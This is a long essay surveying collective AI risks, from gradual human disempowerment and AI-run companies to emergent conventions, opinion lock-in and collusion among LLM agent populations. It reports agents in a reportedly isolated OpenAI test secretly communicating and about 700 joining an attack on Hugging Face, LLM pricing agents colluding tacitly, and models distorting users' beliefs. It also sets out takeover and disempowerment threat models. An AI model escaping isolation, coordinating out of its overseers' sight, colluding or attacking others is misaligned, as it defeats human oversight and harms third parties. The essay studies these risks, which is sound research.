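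Courts are the restraint that AI is least able to remove by itself. An AI-run company still has owners and assets, and a judge can fine it or close it. Deciding who is responsible is difficult, even without AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but, as List recounts, the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. He thinks the company itself should have answered for it. For AI in high-stakes settings, he would have regulators require either that the system can act on moral reasons or that somebody has agreed to take over liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the first requirement is too onerous and that the second only applies existing principles of group responsibility, so AI needs no special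 rules.

Da Silva's reply works well for a shop with a known owner. It helps less with Critch's production web, in which each company sells cheap goods and no customer has an obvious complaint. Chiang described the same gap in 2017, when he wrote that Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped antitrust scrutiny because their dominance didn't raise prices for consumers. Lawmakers would have to close this gap for companies run by people as well. AI-run companies might be easier to investigate in one respect, because agents that give each other written orders leave a record. Anthropic could read what its AI shopkeeper and chief executive had discussed overnight, whereas two human managers could have had the same conversation in person without leaving a record.

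## Gradual disempowerment: when institutions no longer need people

Governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and buy things, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI could remove this reason. People might then lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to seize power. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, and most people know the argument by that name. The argument resembles Critch's production web but covers governments and culture as well as companies.

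The argument consists of six claims.

1. Large social systems such as economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They steer them explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also keep them in line implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
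4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. If this goes on, people will eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. For example, a president who wants the army to fire on a crowd has to consider whether the soldiers will obey. The soldiers restrain the president without voting on anything, and they would lose that influence if drones replaced them.

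David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, illustrated the fourth claim on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Many viewers regret the time they spend on short videos, and many of the videos' makers know they are producing clickbait, but long educational videos get fewer views. If every video maker had a perfectly obedient AI, there would be more clickbait, because the AI would help each of them do what the market rewards.

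### Where the money goes when wages fall

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. Companies therefore mostly make things that people want, and people pay for them mostly with what they earn from work.

Consumer spending was still about 68 per cent of American GDP in 2025. Labour's share has changed more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent of the output of private businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. (This series leaves out government and some other employers, so we can't subtract it from the 60 per cent.)

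A small example shows how a fall in wages could change what an economy produces. Suppose total income is 100, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital get 40. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income on things for people, such as food and housing, and owners spend 40 per cent of theirs. Everyone invests the rest in machines. Spending on things for people is then

0.9 · 60 + 0.4 · 40 = 70,

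and 30 goes to machines. If AI takes over most of the work and wages fall to 20, spending on things for people falls to

0.9 · 20 + 0.4 · 80 = 50.

Nobody has decided to neglect people, but half of the economy now produces machines.

An economy with so much AI would probably grow. If total income triples to 300 and workers get 20 per cent of it, their wages are still 60, but spending on machines has risen from 30 to 150. Machines and people both need land and electricity, so a family looking for a home has to compete with data-centre builders who have five times as much to spend as before.

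A tax could reverse the shift. In the version without growth, the government could take half of the owners' 80 and give it to the workers, which would restore the original 60 and 40. If wages disappeared altogether, the tax would have to be 60 per cent. The arithmetic doesn't make disempowerment inevitable. However, even in the first case, workers would get two-thirds of their income from the government, and they couldn't go on strike if it stopped paying.

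American history also gives some reason for doubt. Labour's share in the same official series has fallen from above 60 per cent in 2000, yet consumer spending has risen slightly as a share of GDP since then. People also live on pensions, dividends and government payments, so the link between wages and spending is looser than in the example. Most of the fall in labour's share happened before companies had AI that could do much office work.

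Many economists doubt that wages will disappear. Even if machines are better at everything, people can specialise in whatever they are least bad at, and employers can gain by hiring them at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but points out that employing people is also a nuisance. Few companies would want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and the law forbids it. He expects employers to see adults similarly once machines are much more reliable. A hospital that let a human surgeon operate would look reckless. Investors would also have less reason to pay for universities, because building machines would bring a higher return than educating people, and people would fall further behind.

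*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this part of the argument into a flowchart that runs from AI with general abilities, through the loss of jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This is because the hazard is an AI that can do any job, which most people would regard as a benefit and wouldn't want to remove.

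### Culture without human carriers

The argument about culture relies on a kind of selection. Customs and beliefs pass from person to person, and those that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. The example is slightly unfortunate, because only an elite among the Cathars gave up sex, and a crusade and the Inquisition destroyed the sect. But a group that refuses to fight is easier to destroy, so the case still supports the general point that some beliefs lead to the destruction of the groups that hold them.

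AI could weaken this selection because machines can also carry and spread ideas. An idea that is bad for people might spread widely among AI systems that write for one another, although the agents on Moltbook seldom answered each other. People also pick up ideas from AI as they spend more time talking to it.

People who have money can still lose control of culture, according to Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author. They can refuse to pay for films and books they dislike, but culture largely determines what they like. Influence also doesn't require wealth. In his example, people in India and Pakistan who have very little money run anonymous accounts that affect right-wing political debate in the United States.

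A commenter in the same discussion made a good objection. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. If wit had been plentiful, the aristocrats could have had a Voltaire who flattered them. AI may make it plentiful, so people who want to stay in charge could get excellent arguments for doing so even if they paid for only 1 per cent of what AI writes. That would help people who already know what they want, but it wouldn't help much if the other 99 per cent of AI writing had changed their minds first.

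### Governments that don't need citizens

Duvenaud says of citizens and their governments, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. The American federal government gets more than 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on personal income and wages. If AI produced that income instead, the government could get its revenue from a few companies, and its army and offices could run without most of its citizens.

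But being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Planters in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved. The government of Belarus needed its workers when it crushed mass protests in 2020, and North Korea needs its workers today. People are safer if they can also refuse to work and their work is hard to force out of them, as it is in research or software. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for rich democracies. People elsewhere might have less protection to lose.

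Countries with a lot of oil offer a partial comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment: Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit's essay about reactions to the paper, gives the example of a ruler with a gold mine next to the port, who doesn't need the schools and roads that a ruler dependent on skilled workers would build. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and it remained one. This suggests that voters can keep control of a government that doesn't need their taxes if they already have control when the money arrives. But Norway still needs people to run the country, unlike a fully automated state.

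Duvenaud also expects politics to become more bitter. If everyone lived on a basic income from the government, the only way for people to become richer would be to persuade the government to pay their own group more. Many citizens would become full-time activists. A government might then see its citizens only as a source of trouble, and governments that found a way to ignore them would be more stable than those that didn't.

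The fifth claim matters most here, because people usually answer a worry about one system by pointing to another. If AI takes the jobs, the state can redistribute the money. If the state neglects its citizens, democratic habits will restrain it. If those habits fade, people can pay for a better culture. Kulveit calls this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable but assumes that another system still works, and the systems all lose the same support when they no longer need people. In the example above, a government has to impose the tax on capital. The owners who would pay it have 80 per cent of the income and can spend some of it on lobbying against the tax, and on newspapers or chatbots to persuade the public to oppose it.

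Another reader of Kulveit's essay asks why modern economies support so many people who don't contribute to them. Pensioners and severely disabled people get money and care although companies don't need their work. The obvious answer is that workers love some of these people, expect to be old themselves one day, and can vote and strike on their behalf. If nobody's work were needed, people who don't work would have no such allies inside the economy, unless the AI systems or their owners cared about them.

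### A body that can replace its cells

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and competition. They don't claim that society is an organism or use the idea of autopoiesis. In the online discussion, Kulveit did describe states and large corporations as "superagents", and said that the person nominally in charge of one is often more like its servant. This view is closer to List's group agents than to Heylighen's global organism.

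One part of the superorganism comparison still applies here. A body keeps its form while it replaces its cells, and an institution can do the same with its people. A company needs its telephones answered and a government needs revenue, but people don't have to provide either. Each manager who replaces a department with software keeps the company going, and after enough such decisions the company has the same name, customers and legal rights but hardly any staff.

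Competition is enough to cause gradual disempowerment, as in Critch's production web, even if institutions have no survival instinct. The superorganism comparison fails when it implies that the whole looks after its parts. An animal has to keep its cells alive because it can't get replacements from outside, whereas a company can replace its people.

### Would the owners lose power too?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people's ownership of the machines undermines the case that everyone will lose power. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to people who own capital. If they do, they can copy themselves so easily that competition will push their wages down to the cost of running a computer, leaving them very little to save. People can also have an AI invest for them, and governments can tax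 AI's earnings.

Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few hands. He accepts that most citizens could lose out in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. But he can't see why the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would let the same thing happen to them. They are few enough to negotiate, and if their AI is honest, it will warn them. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everybody losing power even though engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

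Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. He compared the future owners to British kings. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its history goes back to thirteenth-century customs officials who collected money the king could spend. Today the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. People might own the world's companies in the same nominal sense. Someone else added that losing their savings is a setback for people who can work but could mean starvation for people who can't.

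The British monarchy is a good example of nominal power, but its kings didn't give up their real power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. If the owners of AI companies are like kings, we should expect them to fight to keep their power.

One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested how leaders could lose to AI without a fight. The head of a company might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Anyone who refused such a bargain would have to compete with people who had accepted it. This is possible, but it requires leaders to care very little about what comes after them, which seems unlikely for those who have children.

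Davidson's version, in which a few people end up in control, would still be bad for most people. It differs mainly in the response it calls for, which is for citizens to prevent those few from gaining too much power. If nobody ends up in control, the few also need protection from competition with one another, and an agreement between them might be a good thing. Someone worried about concentration of power would fear such an agreement.

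Davidson also doubts that anyone needs to work on the problem now. A takeover could be complete before people reacted, but gradual disempowerment would be visible while it happened, and people could respond with the help of better AI. He adds that handing decisions to AI may not always be a loss, since a well-aligned AI might govern more wisely than selfish and short-sighted people. Duvenaud agrees that good AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that governments would let citizens have AI loyal enough to help them organise against the government. He also notes that people often see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War.

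Duvenaud thinks there is a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview. That figure is a guess that didn't come from a model, and Davidson's factor of ten is also a guess. Both reflect how worried two well-informed people are, but they are weak evidence of how large the risks are.

### Harms that add up

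The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writers on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI that turns everything into paperclips. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

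Her illustration is set in 2040 and is called MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets, already destabilised by AI, crash, and people riot. They no longer believe officials, so governments can't restore order or cooperate with one another, and regional conflicts become larger wars. A society with more trust and less inequality might have survived the same attack.

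Her account and that of Kulveit and colleagues end in nearly opposite ways. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people suffer because institutions have stopped working, with the electricity out and markets collapsed. In gradual disempowerment, the electricity stays on and markets flourish, but they no longer serve people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both under one heading, which hides a practical difference. Spare power lines and stronger computer security would help against the blackout but not against gradual disempowerment, which they could even speed up by making it safer for companies to rely on machines.

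Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. But world output fell by only about 3 per cent in 2020 and was above its pre-pandemic level a year later. The example therefore supports her claim that shocks spread, but not the claim that the world can't recover from them. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows where the critical thresholds are. Her proposal for a network of watchdogs for different sectors, which would share their findings as financial regulators do, is sensible whether or not the harms could end civilisation.

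### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out much of how people would respond. He objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, in which more automation reduces people's influence and this leads to more automation. Real societies also contain feedback that works against a change, because people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise.

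Interpretation matters because people act on what they believe. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers think it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for their dismissal may join a movement against it, even if the company dismissed them because of a bad investment. Movements against new technology have a long history. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to spoil the data companies use for training.

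Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so disempowerment is unlikely to follow the same course worldwide. Within a country, people whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a bloc against those who have lost their work. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resent taking orders from a machine.

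He calls the most extreme possibility a "social singularity". A technological singularity is the point at which AI starts to improve beyond people's control. A social singularity happens when the expectation of that point changes society enough to redirect AI development. It could come first and prevent the technological one, which would make the prediction of superintelligence self-defeating.

Both accounts allow for some balancing feedback, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback goes too far. Kasirzadeh explains the zigzag line in her diagram of accumulating risk as local recoveries, and she asks how one could tell when balancing feedback is about to fail. Duvenaud says AI will strengthen harmful incentives but also help people see what is happening and coordinate, and that it isn't clear which effect will be stronger. But neither account describes who would resist, how,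 or with what chance of success, so Jedlička is right that they are incomplete.

Events in 2026 support him up to a point. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of American adults said AI is developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, aren't convinced they will be among the winners. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models.

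The lawsuit is a good example of Jedlička's mechanism, because it cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity as a reason to stop them. To bring this fear to court, the plaintiffs had to turn it into a claim under California's rules against unfair business practices, as Luhmann would have expected of law as a function system. Together with the polls, the suit shows that people aren't passive, but it was only three weeks old at the beginning of December and can't yet show that resistance changes anything.

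Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice and stop the process, and they argue that institutions can absorb a good deal of resistance. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, those that hold back lose ground to competitors, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a revolution. The Luddites' defeat fits this argument better than Jedlička's. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the textile industry continued to mechanise. The writers won limits on AI in their contract, but the studios couldn't make their programmes without them.

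We can combine the two views in a simple model. Let *x* be the share of their influence that people have lost. Suppose that the loss grows by 10 per cent a year, because each loss makes the next one easier, and that resistance can reduce it by up to 20 per cent a year. Resistance is only as strong as the influence that people still have, which is 1 − *x*. Then

yearly change in *x* = *x* · (0.10 − 0.20 · (1 − *x*)).

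If people have lost 40 per cent of their influence when they begin to resist, resistance takes 12 per cent a year off that loss and they slowly recover. If they have lost 60 per cent, it takes off only 8 per cent a year, which is too little to stop the loss growing. The turning point is a loss of 50 per cent. People who started with a loss of 20 per cent and did nothing would pass it in the tenth year.

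The model's numbers are invented, and riots or sabotage might work even when nobody needs the rioters. But the model shows that balancing feedback, to work, has to start while people can still withhold something that institutions need. Jedlička's evidence that people are already objecting is therefore encouraging mostly because the objections have started early. He allows that a revolt might fail and strengthen the people it was directed against.

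### Measuring a loss of influence

Nobody can currently tell how close the turning point is, so knowing that it exists is not yet useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that, even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework and a clear definition. It suggests that long-term studies might eventually detect the loss of human authority before the worst effects, but the decline could be too subtle to notice until people have already given up that authority.

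It is also uncertain how well institutions serve people today. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the argument assumes they serve people well enough for people to correct the institutions' mistakes. If that is wrong, proposals that rely on people making such corrections may fail. Duvenaud himself says that people's control over their governments is already weak. A researcher who measured only the change since AI arrived could miss that some citizens had little influence to begin with.

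*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures the narrower risk that an AI will distort what a user believes, values or does, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Following advice doesn't count by itself, because a person can sensibly defer to a good doctor. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but became more common over time. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly than others, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse without intending to.

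These are effects on individuals, and they don't show that any institution has stopped needing people. *Who's in Charge?* suggests how the effects on individuals could be connected to the change in institutions. Before people compete with independent AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects what the AI suggested more than what its users value, important work could drift away from human values while people still have jobs. The labour share wouldn't show this change, because the people in the teams would still be drawing salaries.

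*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. On this view, a city that lets AI decide who gets housing hasn't lost control as long as its council can understand the decisions, challenge them and change the system. But the council could keep the legal right to do this long after losing the ability. Subramanyam Sahoo, whose work the essay on preconditions summarises, describes how people might hand decisions to AI because it is faster, lose the skill to make them through lack of practice, and then be unable to resist.

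An institution could check for this last step. Some hospitals practise working without their computers in case of a cyberattack. The city could switch off its housing software for a week each year and have its staff make the decisions. If they took longer every year, or if nobody remembered how, the council would know that its right to take back control was becoming harder to use.

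## Populations of AI agents: do they behave like colonies?

Researchers can restart a population of AI agents from the same starting state as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with an ant colony. Agents therefore allow a more direct test of whether simple local rules lead to group behaviour that nobody planned.

### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the naming game, which Baronchelli and a colleague had already tried with people. Their populations usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each turn, a program picks two agents at random and shows them the same ten letters in shuffled order. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent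 can see its last five turns, including its partners' choices and the points. The instructions don't mention a population, and agents get no points for agreement across it.

At first, partners seldom match. But an agent that has just succeeded with a letter tends to use it again, so a letter that gets ahead by luck spreads. With three of the four models, the whole population used a single letter after about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

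Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had no preference at the start. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, consistent with chance. By the third turn, agents chose M at least 56 per cent of the time. This bias comes from how they respond to failure. An agent that has played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next with a probability of 0.85. With the letters swapped, it chooses Q with a probability of only 0.45. A tester who asked each agent for one letter would have found no bias. However, the bias is weakly emergent, and the tester could have found its source by giving a single agent invented histories.

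Once a population had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always used the other one. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

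*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the experimenters supplied the reason to agree by awarding points for matching, so the experiment doesn't show which norms agents would form if they had stakes of their own. That is right, but matching earned the same points whatever the letter, so the points can't explain why M won.

### Larger groups and different neighbours

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups by replacing the live models with tables of probabilities. For each possible memory, a table gives the chance that a model will choose each of the two words. They found that interaction can create, strengthen or reverse a preference. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

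Chance matters less as a group grows. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 per cent of runs in the smallest groups shown and all of them in the largest. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. Testers can therefore calculate what a large group will do from the table for a single agent.

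The calculation assumes that any agent can meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks. Large groups of GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but 100,000 agents with only four neighbours each always chose "he". The choice reversed like this in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

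The network had a larger effect on how easily attackers could overturn a convention. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed was 35 per cent if they occupied the positions with the fewest connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 3 per cent if they occupied the hubs. These figures come from older models choosing between two words, so they are a poor guide to how many agents it would take to mislead a population of current ones. But a tester who understood the agents fully and didn't know which ones talk to each other could misjudge the share needed by a factor of ten.

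### Opinions that lock in

In the naming game, agents gain by agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed that incentive. They took 50 agents running on one model, repeatedly picked one at random, told it which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked for its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same curve:

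*P* = ½ · (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first. The model's own leaning is *h*, and *β* measures how steeply it responds to the majority.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent then chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time if the group is evenly divided, but only 4 per cent of the time if 95 per cent of the group supports the second. That is less than the 5 per cent who currently support the first opinion, so the group stays with the second even though its members lean towards the first. If the leaning *h* were 0.3, the agent would choose the first opinion 8 per cent of the time, so support for it would grow and the group would eventually switch to it.

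Argentine ants that stay on the longer branch of a bridge are stuck in a similar way. In both cases, the outcome depends on how steeply individuals respond to what others have done. If *β* is below 1, a group can't get stuck.

Groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. In one run, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the stubborn agents' opinion, although no agent remembered anything. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

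De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. The term is a little strong, because the groups departed from what the models favoured individually, which may or may not be what people want. The agents also saw only one another's positions, not the reasons for them, much like the people who had to move the T-shaped load in silence.

### How much of Moltbook was human

Agents on Moltbook could exchange reasons, though they seldom answered one another. It is also unclear how many acted on their own. About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have in its first days, and anyone could tell an agent what to post.

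*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate autonomous activity from human-prompted activity by timing. An agent left alone wakes on a timer and posts at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8 per cent were irregular enough to suggest human prompting, and the rest were unclear. Some of the site's activity had become world news, including a religion based on crustaceans, but none of the six such phenomena examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently a coordinated bot farm, wrote 32 per cent of all comments.

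Irregular timing is only indirect evidence, since an agent might also post irregularly if it finds some discussions more relevant than others. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But owners had to log their agents back in by hand, so the difference may only reflect which owners were paying attention.

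Researchers also disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to votes or conversation partners, and that no lasting leaders emerged. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and enforced the norms of their communities. Human owners might explain part of the second result, because an owner whose agent has written a popular post may tell the agent to write more posts like it.

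*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) compared 4 million Moltbook posts with human forums and found many of the same statistical patterns, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. This is weak evidence of a society, because attention becomes uneven wherever popular posts are easier to find, whether or not readers learn from one another.

### A group that was supposed to stay apart

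A better example of self-organisation came from OpenAI in July 2026. The company had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a difficult cybersecurity test. The test was designed to keep them apart, and nobody had prompted them to cooperate. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

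Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents with people who improvise when a disaster cuts off their usual communications. Several agents independently invented the same way of addressing messages, some declined to take part, and many acted on a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them. The agents' shared training could explain the parallel inventions as well as any social process could. The investigators also relied on AI tools to read the records, and they warn that their analysis may overstate the coordination.

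### Prices that nobody agreed on

Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high because each expects the others to respond to a cut. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models, but Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents also reach prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on how high prices went.

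*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices don't prove collusion. Suppose two sellers each earn €10 a day when both charge a high price and €4 when both charge a low one, and a seller that undercuts the other earns €18. Undercutting gains €8 once and then loses €6 a day if the other seller matches the cut from the next day on, but it gains €8 every day if the other never reacts. Two agents that both charge the high price may be deterred by the threat of a price war, or they may not have tried a cut. To find out which, a researcher has to make one of them cut its price and see what the other does. Earlier studies of language models mostly inferred the threat from past prices and from what the agents wrote about their plans.

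The threat works only on a seller that values future profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient agent with one told to maximise immediate profit. The patient agent's price settled at $1.65, well below the $1.80 that full collusion would have produced. Markets may therefore be safer when sellers use agents with different instructions than when they all buy the same product.

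### When more agents do worse

Crazy ants solved their puzzle more often in larger groups. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which tested 13 language models in teams of up to 30, argues that the effect of group size on such teams depends on the task. In a disjunctive task, one correct member is enough, so extra agents help only if they don't all give the same answer. Similarly, ten employees are more likely than ten copies of one model to include someone who objects to an illegal plan.

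In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors cancel out. By a standard statistical formula, *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 agents are worth 4.4 and 1,000 agents are worth just under 5. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found such diminishing returns in practice, and found that they set in later when the agents differed.

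Extra agents don't help when their errors are correlated, and having to coordinate them can worsen performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found that performance fell when the agents' coordination method didn't suit the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 to 20 agents could cause a complete breakdown among models that cooperated poorly, because each agent had more partners to plan around.

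Adding agents doesn't always make the work worse. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents chose their own roles, and increasing their number from 64 to 256 made almost no difference to the quality of their work (0.964 and 0.967 on the study's scale). About 45 per cent of the larger group chose to do nothing, which kept overcrowding from harming the work.

### Two theories of what could go wrong

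*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way, like two delivery robots that each wait for the other to go through a door. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even if each faithfully serves its owner. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

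The report also names seven conditions that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, security weaknesses, and emergent agency. Emergent agency means that individually harmless systems together acquire capabilities or goals that none of them has alone. Evidence for emergent goals is still thin. A population that returns to the letter M after a disturbance has a goal only in the sense that it tends to restore that state, and nothing suggests that it would plan to protect it.

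Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned with emergent capabilities in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents. For example, one agent could divide up the work on a financial report, a second find the company's filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. Specialists are often cheaper than one model that can do everything, and common communication standards let them find and hire one another. General intelligence might then arise in a market of agents that no laboratory had tested as a whole, whereas most safety research assumes it will first appear as a single system, which its developer can test before release.

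Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member can solve alone. They would confine agents to controlled markets as one of several layers of protection.

The financial report is a poor example of something unplanned, because somebody has to build the agent that divides up the work. The argument is also partly out of date, because it relies in part on single agents being weak. Most could then handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single system might become general before any network does. The argument from cost still holds, since a company that needs only the figures from a filing has no reason to pay for the strongest model.

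### Agents and ants compared

Some groups of agents resemble a colony more than others do. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a society from a hive mind. Three agents that respectively plan, write and review a program serve the same goal, as worker ants do, while agents that trade for different owners have separate goals. Lee and colleagues also require a society to have shared rules, autonomous members, and lasting interaction on a large scale. They conclude that no population of agents yet meets all these conditions.

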